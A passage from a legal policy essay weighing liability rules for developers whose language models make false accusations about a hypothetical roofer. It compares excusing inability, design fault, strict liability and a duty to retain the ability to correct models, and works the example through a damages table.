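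Under this rule, judges look at the choice the developer made when it still had one. The rule is strongest against a developer that turned down a cheap, correctable design for no good reason. The main objection is that judges are poorly placed to redesign software, particularly in hindsight, and that a roofer cannot afford the experts who would help them. The analogy to product liability law also has limits, because that law, like the EU's Product Liability Directive, mostly leaves out harm to reputation.

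Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Many American courts require the claimant to identify a better design. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's approach is much better suited to cases where a developer says it cannot correct the model, because the developer has most of the evidence. The GDPR similarly requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A small developer could meet much of this burden with a few pages, written before release, listing the risks it considered, the alternatives and their cost.

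**Liability regardless of ability.** Under this rule, a developer is liable for what its model says even if it cannot correct the model. English libel law already comes close to this, because a publisher can be liable without intending any harm. The rule is easiest to justify when a chatbot makes a strange accusation that careful tests missed. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the company that profits from the chatbot can spread it across millions of users more easily than one defamed roofer can absorb it. Judges can also apply the rule without understanding unlearning.

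The main objection to holding companies liable without fault is that they would find it safest to say nothing about individuals. In the United States, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) also bars states, on constitutional grounds, from imposing such liability for libel, at least on matters of public concern. Damages do not stop the model from repeating a falsehood, and Binns and Edwards think most victims care more about keeping it from future readers than about compensation.

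Parts of a duty to keep the ability to correct a model exist in Europe. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build in protection both when they decide how to process data and afterwards, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Garante's 2023 order went further by requiring OpenAI to erase false data it could not correct, so inability led to a harsher duty instead of an excuse. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes efforts to get companies to deal with such risks before they launch an AI product in Europe.

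The best argument for the duty is that it works before anyone is harmed and does not depend on victims suing. But if courts take it literally, the remedy can be badly out of proportion to the harm. Alexander Hanff is a privacy campaigner whom ChatGPT had described as dead. After OpenAI blocked his name, he still demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, which would have taken a service away from millions of people because of a false statement about one man.

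### Control over what models say

A more serious objection to a duty to retain control is that it concentrates power over speech. A company that can correct every copy of a model can also change what every copy says about a massacre or a minister's criminal conviction. A government that wanted such a change would need to pressure only one company. Criminals would also have a reason to break into the correction system, since whoever controlled it could insert a falsehood into every copy at once.

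Companies that run their own chatbots can already change them, so a duty to keep that power would change little for them. It would matter most for models with published weights, because copies outside the developer's control are a check on that power. If a hosted chatbot stops mentioning a scandal, someone with an old copy of an open model may be able to show that the answer has changed. Published weights also let researchers examine a model and let a hospital use one without sending patients' records to anyone. These are good reasons to give up control, and a developer that relied on them in good faith should not be liable merely for publishing.

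A developer that cannot correct the model could still be at fault for how it published it. Testing for invented accusations before release takes little effort, and so does offering a corrected version afterwards. If the developer's duty were only to offer corrections, each user could refuse them, which answers most of the worry about censorship. A public list of false accusations for models to avoid would make those libels easy to find, including the one that names the roofer. New weights, or a filter that does not reveal its entries, would be safer.

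Protecting users' privacy need not prevent a developer from correcting its model. If a model runs entirely on the user's phone, the developer never sees a question or an answer, so it has no logs to search when the roofer complains. But it can still put his customer's question to its own copy 3,000 times and send every phone an update with a filter that runs on the device. A court should therefore not accept a developer's inability to see users' conversations as proof that it cannot correct the model. A duty to keep logs of everyone's conversations would be much harder to justify, and the roofer's case does not require one.

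### The roofer's case under each rule

Suppose the roofer sends the developer a good complaint, and the developer replies that it cannot remove the accusation from its weights and does nothing for a year. In that year the developer's own chatbot gives 120 false answers, 114 of which a filter would have stopped. The trade directory, which runs downloaded weights and has heard nothing from the roofer, gives 20 false answers. The table shows what the developer would owe at $1,000 for each answer. The amounts exclude the home-repair app and are based on the assumption that a developer can in principle be liable for what other people's copies generate.

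| Rule | 114 answers a filter would have stopped | 6 answers a filter would have missed | 20 answers from the directory's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability excuses | $114,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault in the earlier design or release | $114,000 | $0, if only a $50 million retraining would have stopped them | $0 if the release was reasonable; up to $20,000 if it was not |
| Liability regardless of ability | $114,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
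| Duty to keep the ability to correct | $114,000 | $0 | $19,000 if publishing the weights broke the duty; $0 if offering a correction is enough and the developer did so |

The developer's claim that it cannot correct the model makes no difference to the 114 answers. The rules also differ on false answers given before the complaint. The developer would be liable for these from the first day if liability did not depend on ability, or if the original design was found negligent. If it may plead inability and ignorance, it owes nothing for that period.

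The rule about earlier fault handles the directory's 20 answers best, if the developer has to prove its reasons. Unlike the blanket excuse and liability regardless of ability, it distinguishes the grammar laboratory from a company that published a chatbot model without testing it. The rule is also compatible with a narrow duty to offer corrections, which the directory could then install.

Even if the developer is excused for those 20 answers, the roofer may still have a remedy, because the directory could stop 19 of them with its own filter. He has to find the directory and complain to it. If his customers run the model on their own computers instead, the developer may be the only company he can complain to, and what the developer did before release matters far more.
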